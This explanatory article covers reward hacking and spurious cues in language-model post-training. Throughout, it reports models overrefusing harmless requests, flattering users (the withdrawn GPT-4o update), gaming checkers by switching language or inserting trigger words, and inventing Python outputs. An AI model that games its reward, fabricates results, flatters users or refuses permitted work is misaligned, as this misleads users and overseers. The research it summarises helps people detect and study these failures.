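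The example with the mistaken answer key gives a rough idea of why 30% wrong keys might be tolerable. A question with a mistaken key has a $J$ of −0.5, and one with a correct key has a $J$ of 1. If 30% of the keys are wrong, the average $J$ is 0.55, and it reaches zero when two-thirds are wrong. This estimate weights all questions equally and assumes that what the model learns on one carries over to the others. The real limit also depends on how often the model makes the same mistake as the key.

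A model may still improve when trained on wrong labels, but correcting human errors can raise its accuracy further. *Noisy Data is Destructive* checked 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries and corrected errors in 372 of them. Training on the corrected examples raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models.

### Independent errors and errors with a pattern

Independent errors in the reward mostly slow training down. Errors with a pattern, such as raters' mistakes that depend on an answer's length, give the model a rule to learn, and in reinforcement learning it can change its answers to trigger or avoid those errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect checker, training raised the accuracy of both models tested, one OLMo and one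 Qwen, from about 20% to 90%.

| Checker's errors | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Random errors on correct or wrong answers** | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| **Rejects correct answers in a common format** | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| **Rejects correct answers in English** | Rises after a longer delay |
| **Accepts wrong answers that are close enough** | Stops rising too early |
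| **Accepts any answer containing "Certainly"** | Stops rising too early |
| **Accepts any answer containing "python"** | Falls to nearly zero |

When the checker rejected English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. The OLMo model instead learned to add repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Neither habit is related to arithmetic, but the models could still learn arithmetic once their correct answers earned rewards.

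Patterned false positives are more dangerous because $J$ can fall sharply during training. Suppose the checker's only error is accepting wrong answers that start with "Certainly", and 2% of wrong answers do. $J$ is then 0.98. Once the model starts every answer with that word, the checker accepts everything and $J$ is zero. All rollouts then receive the same reward, so the model learns nothing more from them.

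Rewarding the word "python" was worse because the model learned to write Python-like code and then make up the result of running it. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many short phrases and recorded whether answers containing each phrase were initially more or less accurate than average. Rewarding a common phrase that appeared mostly in wrong answers made accuracy collapse, while rewarding a phrase that appeared mostly in correct answers usually just stopped accuracy from rising further. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers tended to disappear before they could do harm.

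A checker's overall error rate therefore poorly predicts how much its errors harm training. One comparison used two checkers: one accepted wrong answers within a certain distance on either side of the correct answer, and the other accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start but led to lower final accuracy, probably because it taught the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

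## How optimisation strengthens and spreads a rewarded habit

A reward model that gives some credit for length will misrank some answers if a developer uses it only to rank existing ones. Training an assistant to earn high scores from it can do much more damage, because the assistant writes the answers and can make nearly all of them long.

### When a rising score lowers the true value

Let $q$ be an answer's quality and $s$ its length relative to what is usual for the question. Among the starting assistant's answers, $q$ and $s$ are independent standard normal variables. The reward model has learned from human comparisons to score answers as $q + s$. In fact, answers get worse as their length moves away from the usual in either direction, and their true value is $q - 0.3s^2$. Being one standard deviation longer than usual lowers an answer's value by only 0.3 points, while being three standard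 deviations longer lowers it by 2.7.

The assistant that best trades reward against drift gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled, which is also the solution behind DPO. Write $d$ for $1/\beta$. For length, the multiplication gives

$$e^{-s^2/2}\,e^{ds} = e^{d^2/2}\,e^{-(s-d)^2/2}$$

This is the original bell curve with its mean moved from 0 to $d$. The mean of $q$ moves by $d$ as well, so the average score rises by $2d$. The average of $s^2$ rises from 1 to $1 + d^2$, so the true value changes by

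$$d - 0.3d^2$$

Researchers measure how far an assistant has moved by its KL divergence from the starting assistant, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new assistant's answers. Each of the two shifts contributes $d^2/2$, so the total here is $d^2$.

| $d$ | KL divergence | Gain in score | Gain in true value | Answers over 2 standard deviations too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
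| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 16% |
| **1.67** | 2.8 | 3.3 | 0.83 | 37% |
| **2.5** | 6.3 | 5 | 0.63 | 69% |
| **3.33** | 11.1 | 6.7 | 0 | 91% |
| **4** | 16 | 8 | −0.80 | 98% |

At first, the assistant gains from better content, and small departures from the usual length do little harm. But the harm grows with the square of $d$, while the benefit grows only in proportion to $d$, so the true value peaks at $d = 1/0.6 \approx 1.67$. At twice that distance, the score has doubled but the true value has fallen back to where it started.

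This reward model would have seemed reasonable before training, since its scores correlated at 0.65 with the true value. Halving its weight on length delays the fall in true value but doesn't prevent it. The peak then comes at a KL divergence of about 28, with a gain of 3.3 instead of 0.83. At the new peak the average answer is 3.3 standard deviations too long, compared with 1.67 before. A better reward model can therefore lead to longer answers, because the true value keeps rising through more optimisation.

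Training also shifts a feature's mean further when the feature varies more among the starting assistant's answers. If the standard deviation of $s$ were 2 instead of 1, the same training would shift its mean by $4d$. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model can increase a surface feature more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

### The curves measured in 2022

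The best-known measurements of this effect come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers to score well on each proxy and tracked how those answers scored on the gold model.

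They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, where the assistant writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, which gives a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell as the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ again the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

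$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is different from the penalty on drift. The worked example uses the best-of-$n$ formula with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$. Its peak is at the same KL divergence as picking the best of about 43 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed that it also fit data up to $n = 60{,}000$.

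The fitted constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score fell less sharply. Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, since proxies trained on fewer were barely better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one made no difference to the gold score, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

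Making the assistant larger did not make the problem worse. Assistants with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising drift had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. In the worked example, too, the penalty only determines how far the assistant moves along the curve.

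Gao and colleagues discuss several ways in which a score can diverge from the true value under optimisation. In one, the proxy score is the true value plus independent noise, so optimisation partly selects for noise. Under fairly general conditions, the true value then rises more slowly than the score but doesn't fall. The worked example behaves this way if the $-0.3s^2$ term is dropped, since the true value then rises by $d$ while the score rises by $2d$. A fall in the true value needs another cause, such as a feature that becomes harmful at levels that were rare in the reward model's training data. The researchers expect this to be the main cause of the falls they measured, and give the example of a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better.

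The experiment used a reward model in place of people, so it doesn't capture the errors that human raters make. If raters favour long answers that don't serve them well, a gold model trained on their choices will also give such answers high scores, and the harm will not show up in the gold score.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat training as choosing among possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a KL budget of $K$ and $M$ comparisons, they prove that the average gain $\Delta$ is limited by

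$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are suitable for a given prompt.

Both limits come from a bound on the best of $N$ normal draws, which is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. A KL budget of $K$ allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of $e^K$ answers, which gives a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, so the data can't support a gain much larger than the best of those would bring.

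Once $K$ passes about $\log(pM)$, more optimisation can add little. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify raising it by about 2.3. The gains from more data are small, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each training set, they found the peak average gold score that best-of-$N$ sampling could reach with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the difference was not significant. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted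 significantly better than $\log M$. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

The proof explains why the true reward rises and reaches a ceiling, but not why it then falls. The researchers' ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons, and optimising it harder never lowers the true reward on average. The average true reward can fall only if the reward model uses its data less well than the ideal proxy does.

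The advice to optimise harder when there is more data also depends on more data making the reward model's errors smaller. In the worked example, if raters like length or the reward model measures quality badly, the weight on length may stay at 1, and the peak at $d = 1.67$, however many comparisons the developer collects. Aouad and colleagues did not test their formula with human preferences, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training an assistant.

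### DPO shows the same pattern

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results also rise and then fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of the penalty on drift. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

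For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, and the largest was less affected, particularly with IPO. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, like the one in the worked example, fitted about equally well, so the measurements don't show which shape is right.

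Length was part of the problem. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a summary's length predicted the reward implicit in the model, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Length was a better predictor in smaller models and in models that had moved less from their starting point. Adding a correction for length to the training objective changed the curve but did not remove the fall, so there must have been other causes too.

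One likely reason is that the DPO loss depends only on the answers in the comparisons. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the starting model gives A and B equal probability. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. The loss is lowest whenever the trained model also gives A and B equal probability, whether that is 50% each or 5% each with the other 90% on C. In a small simulation, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to answers that were not in the data.

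### Over-optimisation without overfitting

The worked example has no training sample to overfit, so the average score would rise by $2d$ on held-out prompts too. The early falls in the DPO experiment don't look like memorisation of repeated examples either, because many occurred before the model had seen any comparison twice.

Overfitting can still contribute, since a reward model that has fitted chance patterns in its comparisons has more errors for the assistant to exploit. Lambert describes an experiment at Anthropic that looked for such errors. Researchers split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant against one model and scored its answers with both. If the assistant exploits a chance pattern in the first half, the second model should not reward it, so the two scores diverge. A preference for length that runs through all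 the comparisons would raise both scores.

| What has gone wrong | First reward model, training prompts | First reward model, new prompts | Second reward model, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The assistant has memorised its prompts** | Rises | Stalls | Stalls |
| **It exploits a chance pattern in the first half** | Rises | Rises | Stalls |
| **It exploits a pattern in all the comparisons** | Rises | Rises | Rises |

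In the last case, only a measure that doesn't share the error can show that the answers have become worse. OpenAI lacked such a measure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model approve of almost anything users told it. It withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's explanation, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the main rewards. The new version did well on standard tests, and users in trials preferred it. Some expert testers felt something was off, but no test before release measured sycophancy.

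### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger case, in which the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. It began with GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of creatures asked colleagues to include them in the check. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

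The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT let users pick a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and avoid taking itself too seriously. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", making mentions about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

The instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. Staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, it tended to give higher scores to the outputs containing either word.

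OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. This would happen if training adjusted parameters that both conditions share, raising the log-odds of the creature words by the same amount in each. Adding 1.6 to the log-odds of a rare word multiplies its frequency by about five, whether it starts at 1% of answers or 0.01%. OpenAI does not identify the mechanism, but it concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training.

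### From a model's outputs back into its training data

Developers often use answers from one model as demonstrations for fine-tuning, which gives a habit a second way to spread. OpenAI describes the loop in five steps:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the model's rollouts.
4. Developers use some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning.
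5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the word.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Suppose a word appears in 0.1% of answers and reinforcement learning triples its frequency each time the company trains a model. If every model starts from the same original data, each one ends at 0.3%. If each later model instead starts from the previous model's outputs, the frequency is 0.3% in the first model, 0.9% in the second and 2.7% in the third.

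This growth requires a reward that favours the word, or a selection step that keeps more of the answers containing it. A model fine-tuned on an unfiltered sample of its own answers should use the word about as often as before, apart from chance variation. Once the word is common in the data, removing the reward stops the growth, but removing the habit also requires changing the data.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after which GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data containing the creature words. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. The fine-tuning data may explain that rise, but the reward may also have affected GPT-5.5's training.

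OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the instruction bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back. Such an instruction suppresses a habit without removing what the model has learned.

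### Gaps in the explanation of the goblins

OpenAI presents convincing evidence that the Nerdy reward caused at least part of the increase. The reward favoured the creature words, which were concentrated where it applied and became more common during training. But the 76.2% figure is a share of datasets and doesn't show how large the advantage was in any of them. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in general, so the reward may have favoured their overall tone rather than the word itself. Rescoring the answers with "goblin" replaced by a plainer word would help settle this. OpenAI also doesn't report training a comparison model without the reward, so the share of the increase that the reward caused is unknown.

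OpenAI also doesn't explain why the creatures were goblins. Commenters on *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, point out that "gremlin" is an old word for a mysterious technical fault and that programmers have long borrowed creatures from fantasy. That could explain why a model asked to be playful about technical subjects would use such words before the reward strengthened the habit. This explanation fits pigeons and raccoons less well, and nobody appears to have tested it.

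The post's author was more sceptical. He or she asked five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and only 2 of 100 answers mentioned goblins. The author took this and similar tests as evidence against a general effect of training on feedback, and thought that coding personas might bring out the habit. But each model answered only ten times with each system prompt, and a model that mentioned goblins in 1% of such answers would still give ten answers without them about 90% of the time. The tests also didn't use the Nerdy instructions, under which most of the mentions occurred.

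AI Beat (2026) suggests that human raters found the Nerdy answers more rewarding without noticing the creatures, but OpenAI blames a reward signal and never mentions raters. That signal could have come from a reward model trained on human choices or from a language model following written criteria. OpenAI describes both methods on its alignment blog, and notes that the second relies on only a small set of human preferences. If a language model did the scoring, the bias towards goblins may have come from that model.

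Goblins were also unusually easy to notice, because a developer can search for an odd word. A slight change in how often a model calls a tool or how confident it sounds would be much harder to trace to a particular reward. *The goblins are the paperclips*, another LessWrong post, argues that the effects of rewards probably spread to other situations much more often than such visible cases suggest, but it offers no measurements, so the true rate is unknown.

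## How separately built training datasets create false cues

The goblin habit in OpenAI's models spread from a reward meant for one personality, but a model can also learn a misplaced habit from supervised data alone. Developers usually assemble that data from many smaller datasets, each made to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. Prompts in the same dataset often share a style, and the model may learn to produce the behaviour in response to the style. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) names this problem after the separate chunks of data.

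The main model studied is Tülu 3, whose developers at Ai2 published its training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. The trained model sometimes answers with unrequested code when a prompt contains formal words like this one.

Even a small dataset can have this effect. Suppose a coding dataset makes up 5% of all prompts, and a certain formal word appears in 10% of its prompts but only 0.1% of the others. Out of 100,000 prompts, 500 coding prompts and 95 others contain the word, so 84% of the prompts with the word are coding prompts. When the rest of a prompt is unclear about what the user wants, the model can lower its loss by making code more likely if the word appears. Adding more prompts from the same sources would not remove this correlation, because the sources themselves use the word at different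 rates.

### Behaviours without a stated boundary

Every picture in the waterbird dataset has a correct label, including the pictures of waterbirds on land. Murray and colleagues argue that fine-tuning data is different because it shows a behaviour in use but rarely shows where the behaviour should stop. A coding dataset pairs requests for code with code, and there is no reason for it to include an equally formal question with an answer in prose. The developers may never have decided what the model should do in unclear cases. For example, GPT-5.1 was given a list of plans, such as going for a walk if it was sunny, with no request attached, and it turned the list into a Python program.

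The contrast is weaker for factual questions, where the right answer is as well defined as the species of a bird. One of Tülu 3's datasets, CoCoNot, has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers deny the claim. A model could fit these examples equally well by denying only false claims or by denying every claim in this form. Tülu 3 learned something close to the second rule, and wrongly told a user that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod.

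### A cue planted on purpose

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) created a correlation between style and subject to see whether models would learn it. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 factual statements of several types, such as which country a place is in or what genre a work belongs to. Each type had its own fixed sequence of parts of speech.

The 7-billion-parameter model completed 92% of the statements correctly with the usual pattern and 51% with a pattern that belonged to another type of fact. The same change lowered accuracy by 51 percentage points for the 1-billion-parameter model and by 54 points for the 13-billion-parameter model.

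The researchers also kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites. The 7-billion-parameter model still gave the original answer 90% of the time, even though the meaning had changed. When they filled the pattern with random words, this fell to 22%, so the pattern alone was usually not enough to produce that answer. The paper's opening example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is a more extreme failure than most of its results.

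### SURF: searching for misplaced behaviour

Shaib and colleagues knew which cue to test because they had planted it. Developers usually don't know what cues their data contains, so Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures). It starts from a written description of a misplaced behaviour, such as contradicting a user who is right. It also needs a long list of attributes that a prompt might have, such as being in Russian or restricting the format of the answer. The researchers took theirs from Tülu 3's training prompts. The search then repeats these steps:

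1. Pick up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits them all. Each round typically produces 360 prompts.
2. Send the prompts to the model under test.
3. Have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the behaviour. Scores above 70 indicate a clear failure.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far.
5. Weight each attribute by the total score of the kept prompts that have it, and use these weights to pick attributes in the next round.

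If an attribute belongs to two kept prompts with scores of 90 and 80, its weight is 170, so the search picks it about four times as often as an attribute that belongs only to a prompt with a score of 40. Scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds. The researchers typically ran 15 searches in parallel, because each one settled on different kinds of prompts. SURF needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models.

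### TURF: tracing the trigger to the data

A second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), starts from a bad answer and looks for its origin in the training data. In preparation, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training answer. The tool converts each description into a list of numbers, so that it can measure how similar two descriptions are, and sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups. It then handles a bad answer as follows:

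1. One language model describes the answer in ten ways without knowing what was wrong with it. A second model, which does know, picks the descriptions most responsible for the failure.
2. For each of these, the tool finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers.
3. It looks up the prompts that those training answers belong to and counts how often each group of prompt descriptions occurs.
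4. It describes the prompt that led to the bad answer in the same way, and reports the description whose group has the highest count as the likely trigger.

For the unrequested code, the highly formal vocabulary group had a count of 831 out of 1,000. TURF does not adjust these counts for how common a feature is in the whole dataset, so a feature that most prompts share could get a high count without predicting anything. Its results are best treated as possible cues that still need testing.

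### What the cues did to Tülu 3

Some cues came from very few examples. Tülu 3 learned who made it from only 220 of about 940,000 training prompts, yet it sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models too. Several training examples contain refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and the trained model refuses harmless questions about that phone.

Other cues lowered accuracy on tests. NuminaMath, a mathematics dataset, makes up 6.8% of the supervised data. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, appears in 23% of its prompts but in only 0.07% of the prompts in the other mathematics datasets. Even if those datasets together had ten times as many prompts as NuminaMath, about 97% of the mathematics prompts with LaTeX would come from NuminaMath. 65% of NuminaMath's answers also use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates these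 answers it may invent the program's output.

Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to problems from another mathematics collection without changing their meaning. With the added LaTeX, Tülu 3 used SymPy 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because it made up SymPy's outputs and often got them wrong.

The researchers tested a second cue with 1,500 logical reasoning questions. Tülu 3's training data includes exercises in extracting information from a text, with phrases such as "You will be shown" and a request for a yes-or-no answer. They rewrote the reasoning questions in that style but did not ask for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The length and accuracy of answers from Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, changed only slightly, so the new style had not made the questions much harder, and Tülu 3's training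 is the likely cause.

### Changing the data and retraining

The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which Murray and colleagues changed the training data and trained new models. For the denied inventions, they varied the number of examples that deny a false invention and the number that correctly answer a question about a true one. Models denied true inventions less often when the training data contained fewer denials or more true inventions. All the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims, as the developers wanted.

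The researchers also varied the number of denials with and without the rest of CoCoNot. Models trained without the rest generally denied true inventions less often. The error therefore came partly from the 250 examples with the same question form and partly from thousands of others that teach the model to disagree. A developer who looked only for that question form would miss the second source.

Another experiment studied the sentence "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 often adds to its solutions. More than 100,000 training examples contain this sentence, and when a mathematics prompt has two numbered parts, the answer includes it 93% of the time. Models trained on the same examples with the sentence removed never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. When the researchers mixed examples with and without the sentence, how often the models used it changed with the mixture.

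These experiments covered supervised training only, without the later preference training and reinforcement learning that Tülu 3 also went through.

### Results for commercial models of late 2025

Murray and colleagues ran SURF on six commercial models and on Tülu 3, looking for five behaviours in the wrong place. The "task focus" column covers answers that deal with a problem and ignore, for instance, the user's distress. Each figure is the percentage of the 75 prompts returned by the search that produced a failure:

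| Model | Refusal | Task focus | Contradiction | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 100 | 12 | 52 | 28 | 0 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 100 | 91 | 39 | 15 | 0 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 1 | 39 | 9 | 32 | 0 |
| **GPT-5.1** | 100 | 63 | 23 | 0 | 4 |
| **Gemini 3** | 13 | 88 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| **Grok 4.1 mini** | 100 | 60 | 13 | 4 | 24 |
| **Tülu 3** | 97 | 100 | 85 | 47 | 13 |

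The table shows that such failures exist and that a search can find them, but it is little guide to how often users meet them. Fifteen searches of ten rounds each would produce 54,000 prompts. A model that wrongly refused just one in 500 would refuse about 108, more than enough to fill all 75 places.

However, the failures were repeatable. The researchers took the top 45 prompts from nine of the searches, reworded each in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to every version. The models generally still failed tens of percent of the time, only slightly less often than with the original wording.

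Exact wording did matter in one case, where Claude Haiku 4.5 told users that correct sums were wrong. Sometimes it gave the same sum as the correction. It rejected "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts but never rejected "2+5=7?". It always rejected the sum after "Is it correct that" and never after "Is it true that". Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in which wordings led to the error. Unlike with Tülu 3, they could not trace the behavior to its source, because the training data of commercial models is not public.

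All these tests used one prompt and one answer, so they don't show what happens in longer conversations. Most used no system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced Claude models' failures but did not eliminate them. Tülu 3 denied true inventions less often when any earlier exchange came before the question, even if the earlier exchanges were also denials. The researchers suggest that the model learned the habit on short, standalone questions, and that extra text makes a prompt less like those examples.

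### Later training and larger models

The evidence is mixed on whether later training removes habits that lower accuracy. Ai2 released versions of Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after RLVR, and Murray and colleagues tracked the effects of several cues across them. One cue was asking a question in Malay, which led to much shorter answers than asking the same question in English. The effects grew at some stages and shrank at others, but generally did not disappear. The model still invented SymPy outputs even after RLVR on mathematics problems.

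Making the model larger did not remove the cues either. The versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters share the same supervised data, and all learned the three cues the researchers compared. The smallest model followed them most consistently.

### Can people spot the problem by reading the data?

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic used this finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8. To study such cases in bulk, Ye and colleagues built an automatic search for ordinary-looking datasets that cause an unrelated behaviour, and found 6,575 of them.

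They then asked machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 datasets. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model. The search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so people may do better on ordinary data. The side effects also don't necessarily depend on a cue in the prompt. Still, the result is a reason to test a trained model rather than rely on reading its data.

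### Does the training method matter?

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked as good or bad. They trained three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on nine datasets in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had a spurious pattern. That produced 162 trained models. The table gives average accuracy at 10% and then at 90%, leaving out two instruction tasks on which most models scored close to zero:

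| Task and spurious pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maths: good answers contain certain words** | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| **Maths: all results lie between 1 and 5** | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| **Questions on a text: good answers contain certain words** | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| **Questions on a text: good answers contain a date** | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
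| **Questions on a text: the answer is never near the start** | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| **Questions on a text: the good answer is always "no answer"** | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| **Instructions: only three words are ever required** | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every task, since preference methods scored higher on mathematics and supervised fine-tuning scored higher on questions about a text. But the change in a method's score from 10% to 90% is a better measure of robustness than the score itself. DPO was the most stable by this measure, as its score never changed by more than 3 points.

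That stability may mean that training changed the DPO models very little, rather than that they learned to ignore spurious patterns. The DPO runs made one pass through the data with a learning rate of 0.000003, while supervised fine-tuning made three passes at 0.00002. DPO's accuracy on questions about a text also stayed near 30% whatever the pattern was, which fits this explanation. A comparison with the untrained models would help settle the question, but the published table doesn't include one.

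Adding irrelevant words or dates barely affected accuracy with any method. The models may still have learned to insert them, since a correct answer with a needless date would count as correct.

### Preference pairs from two models

DPO data can contain false cues when language models write the answers. Under a recent shortcut called delta learning, a larger model writes every preferred answer and a smaller one writes every rejected answer, so nobody has to judge them. Any consistent difference between the two models' answers then predicts the label.

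Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well. If the larger model shows a feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, and the two write independently, then someone who saw only that feature could pick the preferred answer with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose a dataset pairs answers from a larger and a smaller model, and the larger model's answer is always the preferred one. If the larger model uses bold text in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, only the preferred answer has bold text in 63% of pairs. In another 34%, both answers have bold text or neither does, so a guess is right half the time. Choosing the answer with bold text, and guessing on ties, therefore finds the preferred answer 80% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two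 models would not change that rate. Bold text can also be a cue when both models use it equally often overall, since one may use it more than the other in mathematics and less in coding.

Real pairs of models had strong cues of this kind. When Qwen3-4B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the preferred answer was longer 82% of the time. Two pairs of OLMo-2 models had almost no such difference in length. But on mathematics problems, a simple classifier that saw only 11 formatting features, not length, could still separate the answers of one OLMo-2 pair with an AUC of 0.83. It separated the answers of another pair of models perfectly (AUC 1.00).

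Curci and colleagues then trained several models with DPO on the same prompts but different answers. The table shows the average change across seven tests, in percentage points:

| Trained model | Many models, ranked by a judge | One pair of models (average of five pairs) | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2-1.5B** | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| **Gemma2-2B** | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
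| **Qwen1.5-4B** | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| **Mistral-7B** | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

In the last column, the researchers drew answers from nine models and used the models' test scores to decide which answer to prefer. This helped three of the four trained models, as would be expected if drawing answers from a variety of models weakens the cues, but they still gained much less than with a judge.

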